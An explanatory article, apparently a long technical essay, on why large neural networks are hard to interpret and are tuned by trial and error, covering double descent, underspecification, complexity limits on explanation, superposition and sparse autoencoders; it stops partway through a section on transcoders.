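# Why large neural networks are hard to interpret and tuned by trial and error, and what structured and brain-like models might change

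## What large networks are, and what it means to read them and tune them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, then run a training program that uses a large set of examples to adjust the numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers. The networks behind today's chatbots and image generators have billions of parameters. No one can tell what a trained network does, or why, by reading these numbers. It is also impossible to fully work out beforehand which training settings will give the best result, so developers mostly try several and keep the one that works best. Researchers disagree about how fundamental these difficulties are and whether a different kind of network would ease them.

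### A network on two lines

Take the job of recognising handwritten digits. MNIST, a standard collection of such images, stores each one as 784 grey values, which we can write as a list x. A two-layer network turns x into ten scores, one per digit:

h = φ(W₁x + b₁)

f(x) = W₂h + b₂

W₁ is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit, or neuron. Each unit multiplies each pixel by a separate weight, sums the results and adds an offset from b₁. The fixed function φ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The resulting values h are the activations, and W₂ combines them into the ten scores. With H hidden units the network has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters, or 39,760 for fifty units. A large language model is a far longer chain of similar steps, plus an operation called attention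 that moves information between positions in a text.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. It might be the squared difference between the scores and the right answer, averaged over the training examples. The gradient ∇L lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

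θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The number η is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which makes the method "stochastic" gradient descent.

Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one forward and one backward pass. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also find them, but would take 39,760 reruns per step here and billions for a large model. For a loss of half the squared error on one image, let e be the ten scores minus the correct ones. The slopes for W₂ are the products of e with the activations h. Multiplying e by W₂ in reverse gives the slope of the loss with respect to each hidden unit's output, which is set to zero if the unit was inactive. The slopes for W₁ are the products of these values with the pixels. A deeper network repeats the backward step once per layer.

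In linear regression, the loss surface is a bowl, and a formula gives the location of its lowest point. A neural network's loss surface has many hollows, saddles and flat stretches, and there is no formula for finding the lowest point. Gradient descent still tends to find good solutions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a substantial gap between what theorists can prove about this and what experiments show.

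### Parameters and hyperparameters

Training sets a network's weights, but a person or another program has to choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the batch size. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project on machine-translated training text, lists the choices made for its reference language models. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Value in *MultiSynt/MT* |
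|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each update's step | 0.0003 |
| Schedule | How the learning rate changes during the run | Warm-up over the first tenth, then constant, then a linear fall to zero over the last fifth |
| Batch size | Amount of data behind each update | 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Momentum | How much of the earlier gradients carries over into the current step | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | Strength of a steady pull of the weights towards zero | 0.05 |
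| Initial scale | Spread of the random starting weights | Standard deviation 0.02 |
| Width | Number of activations passed from layer to layer | 2,048 |
| Depth | Number of layers | 24 |

The full list of settings is longer, and the settings interact. Lavie and colleagues say the learning rate is often the most consequential optimisation setting (too large a value makes training unstable), but its effect depends on the batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and in a common approximation the noise in training depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

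Tuning means searching through these combinations. Trying three values for each of the eight rows would take 6,561 training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) estimates that a single run, for a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, takes roughly 40,000 GPU-hours, or four and a half years on one chip. After a broader preliminary search, its final runs used two or three peak learning rates per setting, and none was repeated with a different random start. Even after such a search, it is hard to know whether a model is well tuned without training it again. The paper compares its model with a similar one from Nvidia, trained on the same data with the same token budget. Nvidia's model averaged 60.1 over ten tasks, and the paper's averaged about 62.6. That is decent evidence that the tuning was no worse than Nvidia's, but it doesn't show how much better the tuning could have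 been.

### Overparameterisation and double descent

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies the term to a linear model with one output when it has at least as many parameters as training points. Once the parameters outnumber the points, infinitely many settings give zero training error. The threshold rises with the number of outputs. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained the two-layer digit network on 4,000 images with ten outputs each, and it fit them exactly at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or some fifty hidden units.

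Statisticians traditionally expected models to predict poorly on new data at that point. The expected squared error on new data is the sum of squared bias (the systematic error of a model too simple for the job), variance (how much the fitted model would change with a different training sample) and noise that no model can remove. Extra parameters lower the bias and raise the variance, so the error should fall and then rise in a U shape as parameters are added. A model that fits its training data perfectly should have a high error, on the right-hand side of the U, because it has fitted the noise as well as the signal. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

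They then followed the curve past the point of exact fit. The error did peak there, but with still more parameters it fell again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives a linear example of this, with an exact formula for the expected squared error on new data. The outcome depends on 100 features plus some noise. A statistician has 40 samples, uses a random subset of the features, and takes the solution with the smallest weights whenever several fit equally well. With a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the expected error is as follows.

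| Features used | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 3.21 | infinite | 3.04 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

This curve lacks the initial dip because features picked at random are individually too weak to offset the variance they add. It otherwise has the same shape, and the best model is the full one, with 100 features fitted to 40 samples. This result depends on low noise. The signal here is 25 times as strong as the noise, and under the formula, the full model is best only when that ratio exceeds about 1.7.

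The error comes down again because extra features allow exact fits that magnify the noise less. With 40 features and 40 samples, only one solution fits exactly, and computing it involves dividing by numbers close to zero, which magnifies the noise (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). With 100 features, infinitely many solutions fit exactly, and the smallest-weights rule selects one with less extreme weights. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same solution without an added rule favoring small weights. Many researchers suspect that something similar explains deep networks, but this is less certain.

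The peak also doesn't always appear. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognize digits from 10,000 images. Accuracy on new images rose from 89.7% at 6,514 parameters to 95.4% at 27,562, where the fit became exact, and to 96.9% at 932,362, with no peak in error. Correct labels may be the reason. In one experiment in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), the error fell steadily when the labels were correct, but a peak appeared when the experimenters corrupted 10 or 20% of them. In another experiment, on photographs, a peak appeared even without added errors. The more reliable finding, from the right of the curve, is that a perfect fit to the training data often does no harm.

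None of this is unique to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent to work from 1989 and reproduces it with linear models, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) collects other early examples. Wilson also argues that parameter counts are a poor measure of complexity. For example, a polynomial with 150 terms will still fit a straight line to straight-line data if the fitting procedure penalises the higher-order terms more heavily.

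### Are language models overparameterised?

Mostly not, if the word keeps its meaning. It is easy to find it used loosely: *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes large language models as having vastly more parameters than training tokens. Published figures point the other way. Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026):

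6,000 billion tokens ÷ 7 billion parameters ≈ 857 tokens per parameter

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, according to the same source, or about 1,875 per parameter. The usual reference point is 20, from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which estimated how best to split a fixed amount of training computation between model size and data. Developers far exceed this ratio partly because a smaller model takes less computation to run once trained. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gathered parameter and token counts for 257 models. Among conventional models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion, which is still about ten times Chinchilla's figure.

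Wilson notes that many language models are not overparameterised, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) treats present networks as still too small for language modelling. Results about image classifiers that fit their training data exactly therefore may not carry over to language models. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) found no second descent in small language models, but its only training text was a tiny Shakespeare collection, so the result is weak evidence by itself. The term "overparameterised" fits better when a developer trains a finished model further on a few thousand examples.

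Even plentiful data do not determine the individual weights. Swapping two hidden units in the digit network, along with their biases and connections, leaves the function unchanged. Fifty hidden units have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent orderings, so a weight read on its own means almost nothing.

### What people mean by interpretability

Anyone who holds a model can see all of its numbers. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they regard complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory. With enough patience, anyone could compute the digit network's answer by hand, but we lack an explanation shorter than that calculation. People want such explanations for different purposes.

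One purpose is to predict behaviour. A post office may only want to know how often the network will mistake a 4 for a 9, and it can estimate that by testing the network on new images, without looking inside. Developers of large models make broader forecasts with scaling laws, formulas in which the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. These can help developers plan a model before building it, but they do not predict its answer to any particular question.

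Explaining a single output is a different task. Someone whose cheque the bank misread wants to know why the network read a 1 as a 7. A common answer marks the pixels that most affected the score, which backpropagation can find by computing slopes with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. This explanation applies to that one image, and it does not necessarily show the steps in between or how the network would read the next cheque.

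Describing the mechanism means saying what the hidden units compute and how the later weights use the results. For example, one unit might respond to a bar across the top and another to a slanting stem, and W₂ might add both responses to the score for 7. A correct description would also apply to new images, and could expose a bad rule that happened to pass every test. This kind of description is by far the hardest to get, partly because networks store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers can accurately forecast a network's error rate without one.

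Large networks are often both hard to interpret and hard to tune because they are produced by an optimisation process that nobody can solve on paper. Developers choose the objective and run the process, but they can't derive in advance what the finished weights will compute or which settings will produce the best weights. They have to examine the weights after training and find good settings "largely through trial and error", as Simon and colleagues say of training methods generally.

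## The case that large networks cannot be fully understood

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever have a complete and readable account of what a large trained network computes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggested testing such an account by whether a programmer could use it to write a network that recognises images or plays Go, instead of training one. Nobody can do this today. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and write that at present "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They think the field can improve on this. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is harsher, and blames years of meagre results on a flawed founding assumption.

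Pessimists can point to redundancy in the weights, the variety of networks that pass the same tests, the amount of information in a trained network, and the computing time that a search for explanations may take. These are separate arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

### Many sets of weights, one function

The digit network's indifference to swaps of hidden neurons, known as permutation symmetry, comes from the form of its output. Apart from a fixed offset, the output is a sum over hidden neurons:

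f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here wᵢ are the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its offset and aᵢ are its outgoing weights. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so a layer of ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. "The weight from pixel 300 to neuron 7" therefore has no fixed meaning across training runs, because the neuron in seventh place after one run may be in second place after the next, or have no counterpart there.

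The function φ, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), also gives the network a rescaling symmetry, because φ(cz) = cφ(z) for any positive number c. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and offset by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. Take a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, offset 1 and outgoing weight 3. On the input (1, 1) it contributes 3 × (2 − 1 + 1) = 6. With c = 10, the incoming weights become 20 and −10, the offset becomes 10 and the outgoing weight becomes 0.3, so the contribution is still 0.3 × (20 − 10 + 10) = 6. The size of a single weight therefore means little. Rescaling does preserve the sign of each weight, the ratios between a neuron's incoming weights, and the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight of the same neuron.

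*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scale per hidden neuron in addition to the orderings. This gives the digit network, which has 50 hidden neurons, 50 free directions among its 39,760 parameters. Particular networks have further redundancies, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls accidental. For example, if all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

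These symmetries are a good reason not to read weights one at a time, but a weak reason to give up on understanding networks, because researchers can factor them out. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should study the parameter space with the symmetries divided out, so that all reordered and rescaled versions of a network count as a single point. A simple approximation is to scale each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length, multiply its outgoing weights by the leftover factor, and list the neurons in a fixed order. A description like "one neuron responds to a bar across the top, and its output raises the score for 7" also stays true however the neurons are numbered or scaled.

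Ignoring the order of neurons can also reveal that two networks are more alike than they look. Before merging separately trained models, engineers use permutation symmetry to line up the neurons. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the hypothesis that, after a suitable reordering, one could move in a straight line from one good set of weights to another without the loss rising much. If this held generally, much of the apparent variety among trained networks would come from the order of their neurons. Experiments on how networks behave suggest that some of the variety is real.

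### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can get the same test score in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data like their training data.

Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that an infection lasts. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.2 with D = 10. But the epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once under the first pair of values, and about 15% under the second.

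To look for the same thing in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on a photograph collection called ImageNet. The copies shared their architecture, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two copies typically gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed everyday objects in less usual settings.

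The language results were similar. The same researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how alike two sentences were. All 100 scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main test. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

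These models are old now, and the study's evidence on whether scale fixes the problem is mixed. Its larger image model was much more accurate than ResNet-50. Copies of the larger model varied less than copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast ones (1.9 points against 0.8), even though the larger model's copies shared most of their training.

Later researchers have tried to study the whole set of near-best models instead of a few dozen retrained copies. They call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best, and separates three questions: how many such models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different parts of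 the input. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the complete set for decision trees and for additive models, in which each input makes a separate contribution. For neural networks, they can only sample it. Retraining can therefore show that equally good networks disagree, but not how large the disagreement can get. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the concern to forecasting, where equally accurate models can predict different paths.

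An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained the same way. But each trained network is one definite function, and it can be understood without considering the others that training might have produced. Experiments covered later suggest a more serious problem, which is that several explanations can fit even a single network. Underspecification arguably makes it more important to look inside networks, because the usual test can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one.

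*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce the disagreement between models: correct the labels that no good model can predict, use a validation set to find and fix biases in the region around a test case, and adjust pairs of models that disagree in that region. These methods would make the predictions more consistent, but they wouldn't guarantee that the models reach them in the same way.

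### A network may have no short description

A programmer can define, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that there may be no compact way to restate this knowledge, and that people need a compact description to feel they understand something.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, though writers of instructional books have long tried. However many rules of thumb a Go player learns, there is still a lot more to know about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording think image recognition resembles Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any others. For example, adults know that balloons come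 in rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A network that recognises things as well as people do has to store a great many such facts. As evidence, they note that engineers in 2019 could not readily shrink an ImageNet network below about 100,000 parameters, and that nobody could understand the small networks either.

Physicists can summarise an enormous number of gas molecules with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording, who apply their argument to brains as well, say this works because the molecules are interchangeable and have short memories. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique, with a memory that reaches back to the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that scientists concentrate on the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which are compact.

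Part of this argument now has a mathematical form. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(f) of the shortest program that computes a function f. Suppose f is a network and g is an explanation that also predicts its outputs. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a related bound for models that output probabilities. If a model matches the true distribution of its data exactly, no complete and faithful explanation of it can be much shorter than a description of that distribution.

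These theorems rule out less than they seem to. The first is consistent with a short explanation that fails on only one strange image in a trillion, which most people would still find useful. Also, nobody knows K(f) for a real network. A random function from 20 yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output takes about 2²⁰ (roughly a million) bits to specify, but trained networks are not random functions.

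Large networks may be much simpler than their parameter counts suggest. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that a network can reach the same loss by memorising its data, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses few. They estimate complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the region of near-optimal weights shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss: for a small tolerance ε, the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a model has two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½, and w₂ adds nothing to λ because it can take any value. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the number of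 bits needed to describe a good enough model for n data points grows as λ log n, whereas the textbook formula has half the number of parameters in place of λ.

They then estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher λ tolerated less compression. When the models were compressed by storing their weights less precisely, the relation was close to a straight line over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of complexity, but a model with less precise weights still has billions of them, so it is far from a description anyone could read. Urdshals and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which adjusting only 200 parameters taught RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million, a new task at 90% of its full performance. That figure measures how little a trained model has to change to learn a task, and is weak evidence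 of how much the model already contains.

A better reply is that the length of a description doesn't determine how easy it is to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes shorter descriptions as a measurable goal for explanations, but concedes that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. A very short program can be baffling, while anyone can understand how a telephone directory works, even though it has no short description. If networks store their facts about balloons in some regular way, people could understand how those facts are stored and retrieved without learning them all. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually make sense of an ImageNet network.

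The alternative they recommend would also leave some differences between networks unexplained. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 had the same architecture, objective and learning rule, so even a perfect understanding of these wouldn't tell us which copies cope badly with pixelated images. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to complement the study of finished networks, and they hope it will explain how and why particular mechanisms form.

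### Searching for a circuit can take too long

Even if a readable account exists, finding it may be impractical. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always find, in polynomial time, the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input, unless P equals NP. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If P equalled NP, every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is false.

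The proof disguises a known hard puzzle as a network. In the clique problem, we get a list of people and friendships and have to say whether some group of k people are all friends with one another. In outline, the network has four layers:

- an input neuron that is always on
- one neuron for each person
- one neuron for each friendship, which is active only if the neurons for both friends are active
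- an output neuron that is on if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active

For k = 4, the output needs six active friendships. A circuit of at most 12 neurons that keeps the output on has to include the input, the output and at least six friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most four people. Four people can have six friendships only if they are all friends with each other. So a fast method for finding the smallest circuit would also find cliques quickly.

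The theorem assumes that P and NP differ, that we want the smallest circuit, and that the method must work on every possible network, including those designed to be hard to analyze. Hardly anyone disputes the first assumption. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many approximate versions of these searches are also hard, so accepting a slightly larger circuit may not help much.

This argument is weakest in requiring an interpretation method to work on every possible network. ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, φ(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. Networks of such neurons can imitate any logic circuit, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) uses this fact to derive hardness results for neural networks. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce networks that encode clique problems, though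 nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Some weaker goals are easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues show that a search can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that performs the task and has at least one component it would fail without. This is a weak guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with six components in which a circuit of five is quasi-minimal, although one of the five could perform the task alone.

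Hadad and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary trained networks. It removes components one at a time. After each removal, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the remaining circuit's scores stay close to the full network's for every input in a small region around the test images. The more common approach checks only a sample of inputs. The researchers made 100 circuits per dataset with each method and measured how many stayed close to the full network throughout the region.

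| Images | Sampling: circuits that held up | Sampling: time per circuit | Verifier: circuits that held up | Verifier: time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

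The verified circuits were only a little larger, at about 16 neurons against 13 for the digits. Hadad and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the size of the smallest valid circuit. This required solving another problem that is hard in the worst case but that modern solvers usually handle well. In some runs their circuit's size matched the bound, so the search had found the smallest possible circuit in a trained network, even though that search is intractable in general.

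This is good evidence that worst-case hardness need not be an obstacle in practice, at least for small vision networks, but it doesn't yet extend to large ones. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen images. On the digits, the verified search took about 2,000 times as long as sampling, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. Researchers looking for circuits in a language model with billions of parameters have to use faster methods without such proofs. On these four small tasks, more than half of the circuits found by sampling failed the stricter test.

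## The case that trained networks can be taken apart and read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think that a large network's computation divides into parts that people can name, connected in ways that people can follow, though they accept that nobody can read the network one weight at a time. The parts are features, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here", and connected features form circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a common comparison between trained networks and compiled software, which programmers can reverse-engineer without the source code. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) states the underlying belief that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

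These researchers also have an advantage over neuroscientists, who face a similar problem with brains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that an experimenter can record every artificial neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. This solves the measurement problem, but researchers still have to work out which of the billions of numbers belong together.

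### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with, and some neurons have a simple meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one in a language model that responds to French text, and another that responds to six unrelated word sequences, which makes it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If we know only that this neuron is active, we can't tell which of these the model is processing.

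The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is an arrow that represents one feature, and multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which measures how far h extends along its arrow. With five features and two dimensions, the arrows can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose the arrows have length 1, there is no offset b, and only feature 1 is on. The reading for feature 1 is then 1, but the readings for its two neighbours are each cos 72° = 0.31, although those features are off. The readings for the other two are cos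 144° = −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero.

Slightly longer arrows and a negative offset remove the remaining error. If each arrow's squared length is 1.45 and the offset is −0.45, the output for the active feature is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and the output for each of its neighbours is 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0. The network recovers any single feature exactly and makes mistakes only when two or more are active at once.

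| Features on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a bad error because the network misses both features that are on and outputs a weak version of the one between them. But this rarely happens if each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others. When feature 1 is on, the other four are all off with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Two or more features are on together in only 2.3% of all inputs. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the other three, but then it would lose at least one feature on 14% of inputs. If features were on half the time, overlap would work much less well, because when one is on, the other four would all be off only 6% of the time.

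The trained networks behaved this way. When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger layers have more room for overlap, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

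Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons. If one neuron's axis lies along arrow 1 of the pentagon, the neuron responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron, which is either on or off. The network encounters four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on in two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though there is no second neuron for it to overlap with.

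Researchers have recently disputed how polysemantic neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples. One was a circuit Cammarata helped find in an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

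Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron activates on prompts that look unrelated, some about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and others about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but it promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, although it could still contribute different concepts at different times. If neurons are this readable, researchers may not need a second network to separate the concepts in them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, already trace circuits directly in neurons. However, much of the evidence for readable circuits comes from methods designed to undo superposition.

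### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They ran text through the model and recorded 8 billion sets of activations, each a list x of 512 numbers. An encoder turns each list into 4,096 feature strengths:

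f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets to reduce this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using features, and the researchers choose its size, λ, before training.

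Without this penalty, there would be infinitely many ways to write 512 numbers in terms of 4,096. The pentagon has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the activations lie at the tip of arrow 2, which has length 1, the autoencoder could set feature 2 to 1, or it could set features 1 and 3 to 1.62 each, because the sum of those arrows points the same way. Both answers reconstruct the activations, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favors the single feature.

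Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Penalizing their strengths instead makes the strengths too small. If one feature alone explains an activation of size 1, the loss at strength f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's strength is 0.9 instead of 1. Barez and colleagues describe later designs that avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only the k strongest features. Designers also fix the length of each direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making every strength smaller and every direction longer, without using fewer features.

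The features are numbered directions without names. To label one, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. A language model can also write the label, which researchers score by how well another model can use it to predict the feature's activations. Anthropic reports that features did better than neurons on this test and in ratings by a person who didn't know which was which. The labels include DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. When researchers artificially activated a feature, the model's behaviour changed in predictable ways. This is better evidence than a label alone, because the autoencoder was trained without using the features' effects on the model's output.

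The dictionary still depends on the researchers' choices, including its size. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, and the larger dictionaries described the same layer in finer detail. They found no single measurement that reliably showed whether an autoencoder was working. They also left open whether a model is really made of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe it.

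### From features to a traced computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but doesn't show how the network computed them. Researchers use transcoders to study that computation. Each layer of a language model usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which resembles the two-layer digit network and processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, a list of numbers that later layers use as input. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the same input, using sparse features in place of the original neurons.

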